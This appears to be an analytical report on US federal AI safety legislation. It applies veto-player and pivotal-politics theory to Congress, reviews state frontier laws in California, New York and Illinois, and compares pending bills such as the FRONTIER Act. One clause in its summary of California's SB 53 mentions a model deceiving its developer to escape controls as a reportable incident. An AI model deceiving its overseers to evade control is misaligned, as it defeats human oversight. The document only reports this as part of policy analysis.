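# Veto points and the odds of durable federal AI safety legislation in the United States

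## What a comprehensive and durable AI safety law would be, and what exists now

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models. The companies that build these "frontier" models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are subject to general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, and to a few new state laws. They also write their own safety policies. Some researchers, legislators and company staff want Congress to set binding duties for these developers. Others care more about stopping the states from setting their own, and bills often combine the two aims. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick 2026) expects the patchwork of rules to outlast the November 2026 midterm elections and treats a federal standard as a possibility.

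Federal law is hard to change because a bill must pass both chambers of Congress in identical form and then go to the president, and committees, party leaders and senators using the chamber's rules can each block it along the way. Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point. If no bill gets past all of them, the status quo continues, meaning the existing rules stay in force. In AI policy those rules now include state law, so the failure of a federal bill no longer leaves frontier developers free of safety duties.

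### What the law would contain

A comprehensive AI safety law is a federal statute that places enforceable safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. It need not be long or cover every use of AI. It could have five main parts, some much more demanding than others.

The mildest requirement is a published safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards it will apply when a test finds one, and who inside the company decides. Several companies already publish one voluntarily. When the law requires a framework, the company must also follow it and may not misdescribe what it does, but the company still writes the standard it has to meet. Incident reporting rules require the developer to tell a public office, within a set time, when something goes badly wrong. Officials then learn things that companies would otherwise keep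 to themselves, but only after the event.

An outside audit checks whether the company has done what its framework promised. Its value depends on how much the auditor is allowed to see, and on who chooses and pays the auditor. A power to order corrections or stop a release goes furthest, because it lets a public authority's judgment of the risk override the developer's. The closest American model is the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. Penalties give companies a reason to comply with the other parts of the law, but a weak one if the fines are small relative to revenue.

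Supporters of regulation disagree about how far to go. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) thinks FDA-style licensing of frontier models is probably a bad idea, and lists lighter measures that Congress might consider, none of which he thinks would burden innovation much: mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection, and transparency rules for model development. A federal statute with a framework duty, incident reports and a modest fine would fall at the weak end of the definition above. A statute that let an agency halt a release would go much further and be much harder to pass. An estimate of when Congress will enact "a comprehensive law" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which kind of law is meant.

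Narrower laws fall outside the definition even when they concern AI. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A law on chatbots for children would also govern only one kind of product or harm, without placing a general duty on developers to assess what their strongest models could do. Executive orders fall outside the definition too. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, without a vote in Congress.

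### What durable means

A law is durable if it stays on the books, it keeps its main provisions, and the government enforces it. A law can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and past laws have failed each one.

The most obvious way for a law to fail to last is repeal. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, through the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act. It repealed most of that law the following year, after many of the people it covered objected to paying for it. Congress can also weaken part of a law, which is less visible. In 2017 it cut the Affordable Care Act's tax penalty for going without health insurance to zero and left the rest of the act in place. A law can also come to cover less without any change to its text. For example, a law that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power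 will cover fewer of the leading models as developers learn to train them with less.

The government can stop enforcing a law without changing the statute, so counting only repeals would miss such failures. An April 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok by January 2025 or see it barred from American app stores. Trump instructed the Justice Department not to enforce the law and renewed that instruction through 2025.

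For AI the third sense may matter most, since a framework duty needs officials who read the frameworks and are willing to sue. A law's durability also remains untested until a president or a majority in Congress wants to be rid of it.

### The procedural terms

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes because senators can filibuster, or block a bill by prolonging debate, unless three-fifths of the chamber votes to end the debate. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass spending and tax measures.

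The president may veto a bill that both chambers have passed. Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A must-pass bill is one that Congress feels bound to enact, which makes it an attractive place to attach measures that might fail alone. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy. ABC News's *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) lists it among the business awaiting Congress after the November election, along with government funding, a farm bill and changes to surveillance law.

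Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme. It comes in very different strengths:

- A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. Federal rules on the privacy of medical records work this way.
- A federal ceiling forbids states to go further. Bullock cites the federal law on medical devices, under which a state may not impose requirements that differ from the federal ones, and notes that an intricate system of federal regulation stands behind that ban.
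- A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not Congress puts anything in their place. The version that the House passed in May 2025 would have run for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in the summer to strip a weakened form of it from a reconciliation bill.

Much of the argument over AI law is about how broadly Congress should preempt state laws and what federal rules should accompany preemption. Supporters of preemption worry that state rules will pile up before anyone understands the technology, and that early rules are hard to undo. Bullock grants the point, and adds that frontier AI development is largely interstate commerce, which the federal government would ideally regulate. The objection is to broad preemption without substantive federal rules. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services"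 but left alone state laws on matters such as airport zoning and lost luggage, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have reached almost any state law aimed at AI. Bullock would limit preemption to what the federal rule covers. If Congress enacted transparency duties for frontier developers, it would preempt state transparency laws for those developers and nothing else.

### What is in force in December 2026

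One state law on frontier AI safety is in force, and two more take effect on January 1, 2027.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have required yearly outside audits and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On September 29, 2025, he signed a milder successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

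California's *SB 53* (2025) regulates frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

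All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). A developer has 15 days to report an incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The short list of reportable incidents includes a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on such risks and report them.

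Enforcement is the weak part of SB 53. The state attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company in the large group. The law requires no outside audit and gives no official the power to order changes to a model or hold back its release. It does require a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, which partly addresses the problem of aging thresholds.

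New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on that December dropped the ban. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, a trade publication, November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must still publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for these developers.

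Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, resembles the other two, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

Together, the three states will soon cover four of the five parts of a comprehensive law: frameworks, incident reports, penalties and, in one state, audits. California and New York both began with bills that would have restricted the release of dangerous models, and both governors refused to sign that restriction into law. If two states under Democratic control would not enact it, a divided federal government is unlikely to do so soon unless the politics change. A federal disclosure law seems more plausible, because state laws will already require large developers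 to do most of what it would probably require.

### The Congress that sits in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026. Lee (2026) reported on December 4, in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, that they had won 260 of the 435 House seats. Republicans hold 173, and two Louisiana seats await runoffs, so the final margin will be between 85 and 89 seats. The Associated Press reported in *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) that Democrats gained nine Senate seats and will have a majority of 56 to 44, including two independents who sit with them.

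The 120th Congress meets at noon on Sunday, January 3, 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Day of a New Congress* explains that the Constitution sets this date unless the outgoing Congress chooses another by law. Until then, Republicans control both chambers and can try to attach AI provisions to the defense bill or to government funding.

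Democrats cannot legislate alone even with these majorities. If all 56 of their senators vote together, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and between 28 and 30 Republican representatives. Preemption bills that only Republicans want would be even harder to pass. Bullock counted seven Democratic senators whose votes Republicans needed in late 2025. From January they will need 16, and the bills will also have to pass a House that Democrats control.

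### Blocking and promoting

Advocates of AI safety can try to block federal provisions they think harmful, chiefly preemption that would remove state laws and put little in their place, or they can try to write and pass a federal bill of their own. Blocking can succeed at a single veto point, but it leaves the country with whatever the states have enacted. Passing a bill requires getting past every veto point, and its supporters may have to accept the preemption that blockers oppose to win the last few votes.

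## Veto players, pivots and the conditions for changing a law

A bill's chances depend on who has to agree, what each of them wants, and which rules stay in force if they fail to agree. The number of veto points is a poor guide, because a bill can get past many of them quickly if everyone who controls one wants it, and can die at the first if a single person does not. Two theories from political science build on these three factors. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) covers every kind of political system. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) covers only the US Congress, including the supermajority rules for ending a filibuster and overriding a veto.

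### Veto players and the win set

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of each chamber can override a presidential veto.

The theory puts policies on a scale. Each player has an ideal point, which is the policy that player would choose alone, and prefers whichever of two policies lies nearer to it. A player with ideal point x, facing a status quo q, will therefore accept anything between q and 2x − q, the point equally far from x on the other side. If the ideal point is 4 and the status quo is 2, the player accepts anything from 2 to 6. The win set is the set of policies that every veto player accepts. When it is empty, the status quo stays, even if every player dislikes it. When it is large, many different bills could pass, so the law can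 still change if a few of them fail for unrelated reasons. Tsebelis therefore uses the size of the win set to measure how easily a political system can change its laws.

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the win set, because any bill must then satisfy one more player. The distance between players also matters. If the status quo is 0, players whose ideal points are 4 and 5 can agree on any policy up to 8. If the first player's ideal point were 1 instead, they could agree only on policies up to 2.

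Under the absorption rule, a veto player whose position lies between those of the others adds no obstacle to changing a law. Suppose that players at 1 and 6 on a line both prefer a new policy to the status quo. Each player prefers the policy on their own side of the midpoint between the two policies. The players at 1 and 6 are therefore both on the new policy's side, and so is anyone between them. Tsebelis proves the same result for any number of dimensions.

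France in the 1980s illustrates the rule. President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in parliament and refused to sign its government's ordinances, which are decrees with the force of law. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto. Had Mitterrand belonged to the majority, the choice between an ordinance and a law would have made no political difference.

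If American parties were as disciplined as French ones, the same rule would count a party that controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency as one veto player. If one party held two of the three and the other party held the third, there would be two. By that count, the veto players from January 2027 will be the Democrats in Congress and President Trump. Tsebelis does not think this count works for the United States, where majorities shift from bill to bill. He counts three veto players, whose distance from one another changes over time.

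Shifting majorities also make a chamber slightly more flexible than a single person. If one group of 218 representatives will not support a bill, a different 218 might. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Bill Clinton's health care plan failed in 1994 while Congress could still pass small changes to health care later. The status quo lay between the positions of the House, the Senate and the president. Three individuals with those positions could not have agreed on any change, but two large chambers could agree on small ones.

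The higher the share of votes a chamber requires, the smaller its win set, the set of policies that could replace current law. A high enough requirement can leave the win set empty. A supermajority rule shrinks it less when the chamber's members mostly agree. Tsebelis treats the Senate as a supermajority institution because of the filibuster. That helps explain a finding that had puzzled political scientists. David Mayhew found in 1991 that Congress enacted about as many important laws when the parties split control of the presidency and Congress as when one party held both. If the Senate minority has to agree anyway, which party holds the presidency matters less than one would expect.

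The win set is the range of possible laws, and the player who writes the final offer largely decides where in that range the law falls. In the United States this player is Congress, since the president can only accept or veto a finished bill. Presidents dominate public debate about legislation, but congressional committees changed Clinton's health care draft so much, and in such contradictory ways, that its supporters abandoned it.

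### The pivots and the gridlock interval

The 100 senators can be ranked from the one who wants the strictest AI safety rules to the one who wants the weakest. A simple majority depends on the senators in the middle. To overcome a filibuster, a bill that tightens the rules needs the support of the 60th senator, whose vote completes the three-fifths needed to end debate and who is called the filibuster pivot. The veto pivot is the member whose vote completes the two-thirds majority needed to override a presidential veto.

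In the MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik describes the order of moves in Krehbiel's model. The median legislator, whose policy preferences fall in the middle, proposes a bill or keeps the status quo. The filibuster pivot decides whether the bill goes forward. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto. Since the median legislator knows all this in advance, the model predicts that Congress will pass only bills that the pivots accept.

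Some existing policies cannot be changed because a move in either direction would lose a pivot's support. These policies form the gridlock interval. The wider it is, the fewer laws Congress can change. Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, showed that supermajority procedures lead to gridlock under all but extreme conditions, whether or not one party controls both branches.

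The model also predicts that when gridlock ends, bills pass with large, usually bipartisan coalitions, because a bare majority is too small. It predicts that policy changes are often large, because only policies far from the center can move at all. Magazinnik's lecture uses family leave as an example of a bill stuck at the president's position. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Congress failed to override either veto. Clinton signed one in February 1993, sixteen days after taking office. David Brady and Craig Volden developed much the same theory in *Revolving Gridlock*.

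Krehbiel's model has no parties or interest groups, and members cannot trade their votes for spending in their districts. It puts all policy on a single line from left to right, and it assumes that any member can propose an amendment on the floor, although House leaders tightly control which bills and amendments get a vote.

### A worked example with AI safety rules

Suppose the strictness of AI safety law is measured from 0 to 10, where 0 means frontier developers have no safety duties and 10 means they need a federal license for every release. This example uses invented numbers and ignores veto overrides. The House median is at 6, the Senate median at 5.5, the president at 1 and the status quo at 2.

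Two senators matter besides the median, because a bill needs 60 votes to survive a filibuster. The 60th senator counting from the strictest, at 4, decides whether a bill to tighten the rules can survive, and the 60th counting from the most lenient, at 6, decides whether a bill to loosen them can. The table shows what each player would accept in three situations.

| Player | Status quo 2, president at 1 | Status quo 2, president at 5 | Status quo 7, president at 1 |
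|---|---|---|---|
| House median (6) | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 5 to 7 |
| Senate median (5.5) | 2 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 4 to 7 |
| 60th senator from the strict end (4) | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 7 |
| 60th senator from the lenient end (6) | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 5 to 7 |
| President | 0 to 2 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 7 |
| All of them | nothing new | 2 to 6 | 5 to 7 |

With the president at 1, nothing can pass. Both chambers and the 60th senator want stricter rules, but the president wants weaker ones. Under the absorption rule, abolishing the filibuster would not help the bill, because the 60th senator stands between the president and the House. Winning over a few more senators would not help either, unless advocates won enough of them to override a veto.

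If an AI disaster moves the president to 5 and everyone else stays put, anything from 2 to 6 can pass. The 60th senator is now the most reluctant player and sets the upper limit. The result will be close to 6 if the House writes the bill and 5.5 if the Senate median writes it. One person's change of mind has moved the law from 2 to 5.5 or higher, the kind of jump that Krehbiel's model predicts.

How far the law can move depends on where it stood before. If Congress had already passed a modest law at 3, the 60th senator would accept nothing above 5 after the disaster, and with a law at 4 would accept no tightening at all. So a weak law can make a stricter one harder to pass later, because it satisfies the people whose votes the stricter law would need. A weak law can also help a stricter one pass, since it can create an agency and companies may get used to complying, but the model captures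 neither of these effects.

Suppose the president is again at 1 and states pass strict laws that raise the effective status quo to 7. A state law binds developers only in connection with that state, but if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, those rules are in practice the national status quo. At 7, the rules are stricter than the House, the Senate and the president would like, and anything from 5 to 7 can pass. Congress could then enact a federal law that is much stricter than the president's ideal but weaker than what the states already require. State laws would therefore make it possible to pass a federal law that loosens the rules, provided the federal law is a ceiling rather than a floor.

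The result depends heavily on the senator at 6. If that senator were at 7, content with the state laws as they are, no bill to loosen them could get 60 votes, and they would stay in force. So 41 senators who like the state laws can protect them, even against the House, the president and a majority of the Senate. From January 2027 there will be 56 Democratic senators, and about three-quarters of them would be enough to do this.

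The state laws in force by then, which mostly require disclosure, will probably be closer to 3 or 4 on this scale than to 7. With the president at 1, the gridlock interval runs from 1 to 6 and would include these laws, so Congress could not tighten or loosen them through an ordinary bill that dealt only with strictness. With the president at 5, the interval narrows to 4 through 6, and Congress could tighten a status quo at 3.

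If the 67th senator and the 290th representative, counting from the strictest, were both at 3, Congress could pass a law of up to 4 over the president's veto.

Tsebelis does not judge whether a system that resists change is good, because the answer depends on whether people like the status quo. Those who do want stability, and the rest want change. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and is surprised at how often people ignore it. In 2024, when no state had a frontier safety law, advocates of AI safety had good reason to complain about the filibuster. But the filibuster also makes it harder for Congress to override each state law they win.

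### Preemption as a second dimension

So far the example has treated preemption only as a way to weaken the rules, but many legislators care about it for its own sake. Some want one national rulebook whatever its content, and others want states to keep their authority. A bill can then combine strictness and preemption in different amounts, and the combination can pass where either part would fail alone.

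Suppose two groups in Congress must both agree to change a law. One wants strict duties and little preemption, with an ideal point of 8 on duties and 2 on preemption. The other wants weak duties and broad preemption, with an ideal point of 2 on duties and 8 on preemption. The status quo is 2 on both. These numbers are also invented. Each group prefers the policy closest to its ideal point in straight-line distance.

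| Policy (duties, preemption) | Distance for the group that wants duties | Distance for the group that wants preemption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (2, 2) | 6.0 | 6.0 | |
| Duties only (5, 2) | 3.0 | 6.7 | second group refuses |
| Preemption only (2, 5) | 6.7 | 3.0 | first group refuses |
| Both (5, 5) | 4.2 | 4.2 | both accept |

The package works because each group gives up something it cares about less than what it gains. If the first group cared much more about state authority than about duties, it would refuse the package as well. In this example, it would refuse if it weighted the squared gap on preemption more than three times as heavily as the squared gap on duties.

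Legislators have already tried combinations of this kind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The three-year limit reduces the amount of preemption in the package. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as one would expect from people who value state authority highly or whose ideal on duties is far from 5.

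A second dimension also makes outcomes less predictable. Under simple majority rule, some package can almost always beat the status quo, and another can often beat that package. Supermajority rules prevent many of these changes. The prospects for AI legislation therefore depend less on how many bargains are possible than on how many both 60 senators and the president would accept.

### How well the theory fits the record

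Krehbiel tested the model on Mayhew's list of landmark laws since the Second World War. Congress passed fewer of them when the gridlock interval had widened, and divided government made little difference by itself. Later researchers had trouble reproducing this result. *When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics* (Chiou and Rothenberg, 2003), which combined preferences, procedures and parties in its models, did not reproduce it.

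These theories are hard to test partly because researchers cannot observe a legislator's ideal point and must infer it from recorded votes. But party leaders influence which bills come to a vote, so the votes are partly a product of the process that the theories are meant to explain. Locating existing policies is even harder. Most tests assumed that these policies were spread evenly from left to right. Woon and Cook (2015), in *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies*, object that this contradicts the theory, because a law that Congress changed last year should now be inside the gridlock interval, leaving Congress less to do this year.

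They estimated models that track this history and found that both pivots and parties affect how much Congress enacts, though the majority's leaders seem to control the agenda only on highly visible legislation. This is a reason for caution in applying Krehbiel's model to AI, because a comprehensive safety law would be highly visible. Even a bill that the pivots accept might never reach the floor if it splits the majority party.

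Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, suggested another reason for the weak results. The theory is about conflict between left and right, but many landmark laws have nothing to do with that conflict. They divided the landmark laws of the 80th to the 113th Congresses (1947 to 2014) by content into ideological and non-ideological laws. Laws counted as ideological if they changed the level of economic regulation, redistribution or government spending, or dealt with social questions, military force or the country's role in international bodies. The non-ideological laws included government reorganization, disaster relief and research programs such as the National Cancer Act of 1971.

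When laws are sorted this way, the data fit the theory. Congress passed fewer ideological laws when the gridlock interval was wider. It also passed more non-ideological ones, perhaps because members who could not agree on the contested questions spent their time on the rest. The model explained the ideological laws better than theories based on the majority party's control of the agenda did, which is in some tension with Woon and Cook's result for visible laws. The researchers had to judge which laws were ideological, and a few dozen Congresses make a small sample. Still, the result suggests that it is more useful to ask which kinds of law gridlock stops than whether it stops legislation in general.

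The importance of each pivot has also varied over time. The filibuster pivot explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s because senators rarely used the filibuster then. The veto pivot matters mainly when the president has enough public support to influence Congress. If Trump is unpopular in 2027 and 2028, his position may be a weaker barrier than in the worked example, since more Republicans would be willing to vote against it.

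### Whether AI safety divides the parties

A comprehensive AI safety law is ideological in content because it places new duties on businesses. Gray and Jenkins put environmental regulation of companies in the same category. A law creating a federal center that tested models but had no power over developers would be more like the National Cancer Act. A wide gridlock interval is therefore most likely to stop the parts of an AI bill that safety advocates want most.

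The theory depends on the distance between legislators, so it also matters how far apart Democrats and Republicans are on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found in its surveys that Republican local officials consistently supported government regulation of AI less than Democrats did. The partisan gap was wider over policy than over AI's effects, but it seemed to narrow between 2022 and 2023, and a majority of the Republican officials supported regulation by the end. Those officials do not vote in Congress, and the surveys predate the fight over preemption.

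Parties in other countries appear more clearly divided over AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Parties of the mainstream and radical right favored promoting AI without restriction. The left was more critical but disagreed about what to do, and only the radical left clearly favored restricting AI. The speeches were about AI and work, though, and a politician who opposes rules to protect jobs might still support rules against AI-made biological weapons.

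Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats in Congress generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that each party was divided. The Democratic split matters because Democrats will control both chambers. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group ready to compromise with Republicans and another that wants sweeping rules, and reports that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft.

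In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator who voted against it. A majority of Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. But a vote for removal did not necessarily mean opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote shows that a bare moratorium could not win a majority, but it gives little idea of what senators would accept in exchange for federal rules.

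Data centers offer a second test, though the issue is cost rather than safety. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make AI data centers pay for the energy infrastructure they need (Scott, 2026, *House Votes 417-3 To Make AI Data Centers Cover Their Own Energy*). Two weeks later Senate Democrats blocked it because they considered it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

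In the simple model, Democrats should have accepted the bill if it moved policy toward what they wanted. But legislators look beyond a single vote. Some fear that voters will punish a compromise, some do not want to give the other party a success before an election, and some expect a better offer later. Senate Democrats had reason to consider all of this in September 2026, five weeks before an election. So a safety bill that improves on the status quo can still lose the votes of legislators who want safety rules, especially when they expect to have more power soon.

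In November the cost provision came back inside a much larger bill that would also speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the bill. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists the 25 opponents, most of them Democrats. This was a procedural vote, so a senator who supported it could still oppose the final bill. The vote still illustrates how a provision that failed by itself can reach 60 votes in a package, while losing some of the people who care about it most.

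The only evidence on frontier safety itself comes from bills and negotiations. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia 2026) traces it to a broader bill called the Great American AI Act. In the Senate, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a safety bill but had not reached agreement by late September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection stopped a safety bill by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

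These cases suggest that the parties overlap on disclosure and audits but are further apart on anything that would let an official overrule a company. A disclosure law may behave more like the non-ideological laws in Gray and Jenkins's data, even though it regulates business, while a law letting officials stop a release would almost certainly behave like an ideological one. The overlap may not last, because parties often take opposing sides on a new issue once voters and donors start to care about it. A Democratic majority that wrote the bill alone would also give Republicans a reason to oppose measures that some of them now support.

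## The path of a bill through Congress, and where AI safety bills have stopped

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed a bill placing safety duties on frontier developers, and no such bill had come to a recorded floor vote in either. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills and start again from the first veto point.

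### The proposals

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Enforcement | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing before release | Department of Energy | No preemption | No floor vote |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Safety frameworks, independent verification | Daily fines; state attorneys general share enforcement | Three-year ban on state laws about AI development | Sponsors turned its frontier part into the FRONTIER Act |
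| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | The same six representatives | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Ceiling on three subjects | In two House committees |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Federal power to block releases | Preemption of state AI laws | Talks stalled |
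| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Civil penalties, emergency power to stop a model | Federal floor | Bill text still to come |

The bill by Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut comes closest to a licensing system. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer above a set computing threshold would have to submit its models for government testing before marketing them. The program would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, as Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains, and Congress would get a plan for a permanent system within 360 days. The bill also counts serious damage to jobs, competition or civil liberties as an adverse AI incident. This definition is much broader than the mass-casualty events in California's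 law, so more people have a reason to oppose the bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state AI laws in return for federal duties. Their 269-page June draft covered frontier models, workforce programs and the sharing of cyber threat information. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would also displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, Roll Call reported. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

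The sponsors then took out the frontier rules, rewrote them and introduced them on July 23 as the 74-page FRONTIER Act. The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Everyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year. The $50 million threshold covers young companies that spend heavily before they sell much, which California's $500 million revenue threshold can miss.

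The third tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These developers would have to hire a private verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they control catastrophic risk well enough. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with very large expected benefits could pass even with a good deal of risk.

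If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for other violations. But the same section would bar every other federal official from restricting a model on these grounds, leaving that power to one member of the president's cabinet.

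The bill also lets a new Commerce official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

The June draft's preemption clause would have displaced state laws on AI development in general for three years. The July bill's clause has no end date, but it covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It leaves alone general laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting children. The July bill is harsher on the three state frontier laws that the sponsors' summary names as its targets, because its preemption doesn't expire. California's protections for employees who report risks would probably survive, because they fall outside the subjects the bill covers.

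Safety groups were more favorable to this version. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on outside audits of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less enthusiastic.

The Senate draft might have gone further than the House bill. Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, so the draft could have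 ended up stronger or weaker than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which has similar duties to the FRONTIER Act but treats state law differently. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wants Utah and other states to have room to write their own safeguards, so the House doesn't divide strictly by party on preemption.

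Other proposals are narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require a "kill switch" that a person can operate. Hawley has also announced legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

### Committees and their chairs

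A new House bill is first referred by the Speaker to the committees that handle its subject, in practice on the advice of the House parliamentarian. If a bill covers several subjects, one committee takes the lead and others receive the parts that concern them. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and also to Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed no further action by early September.

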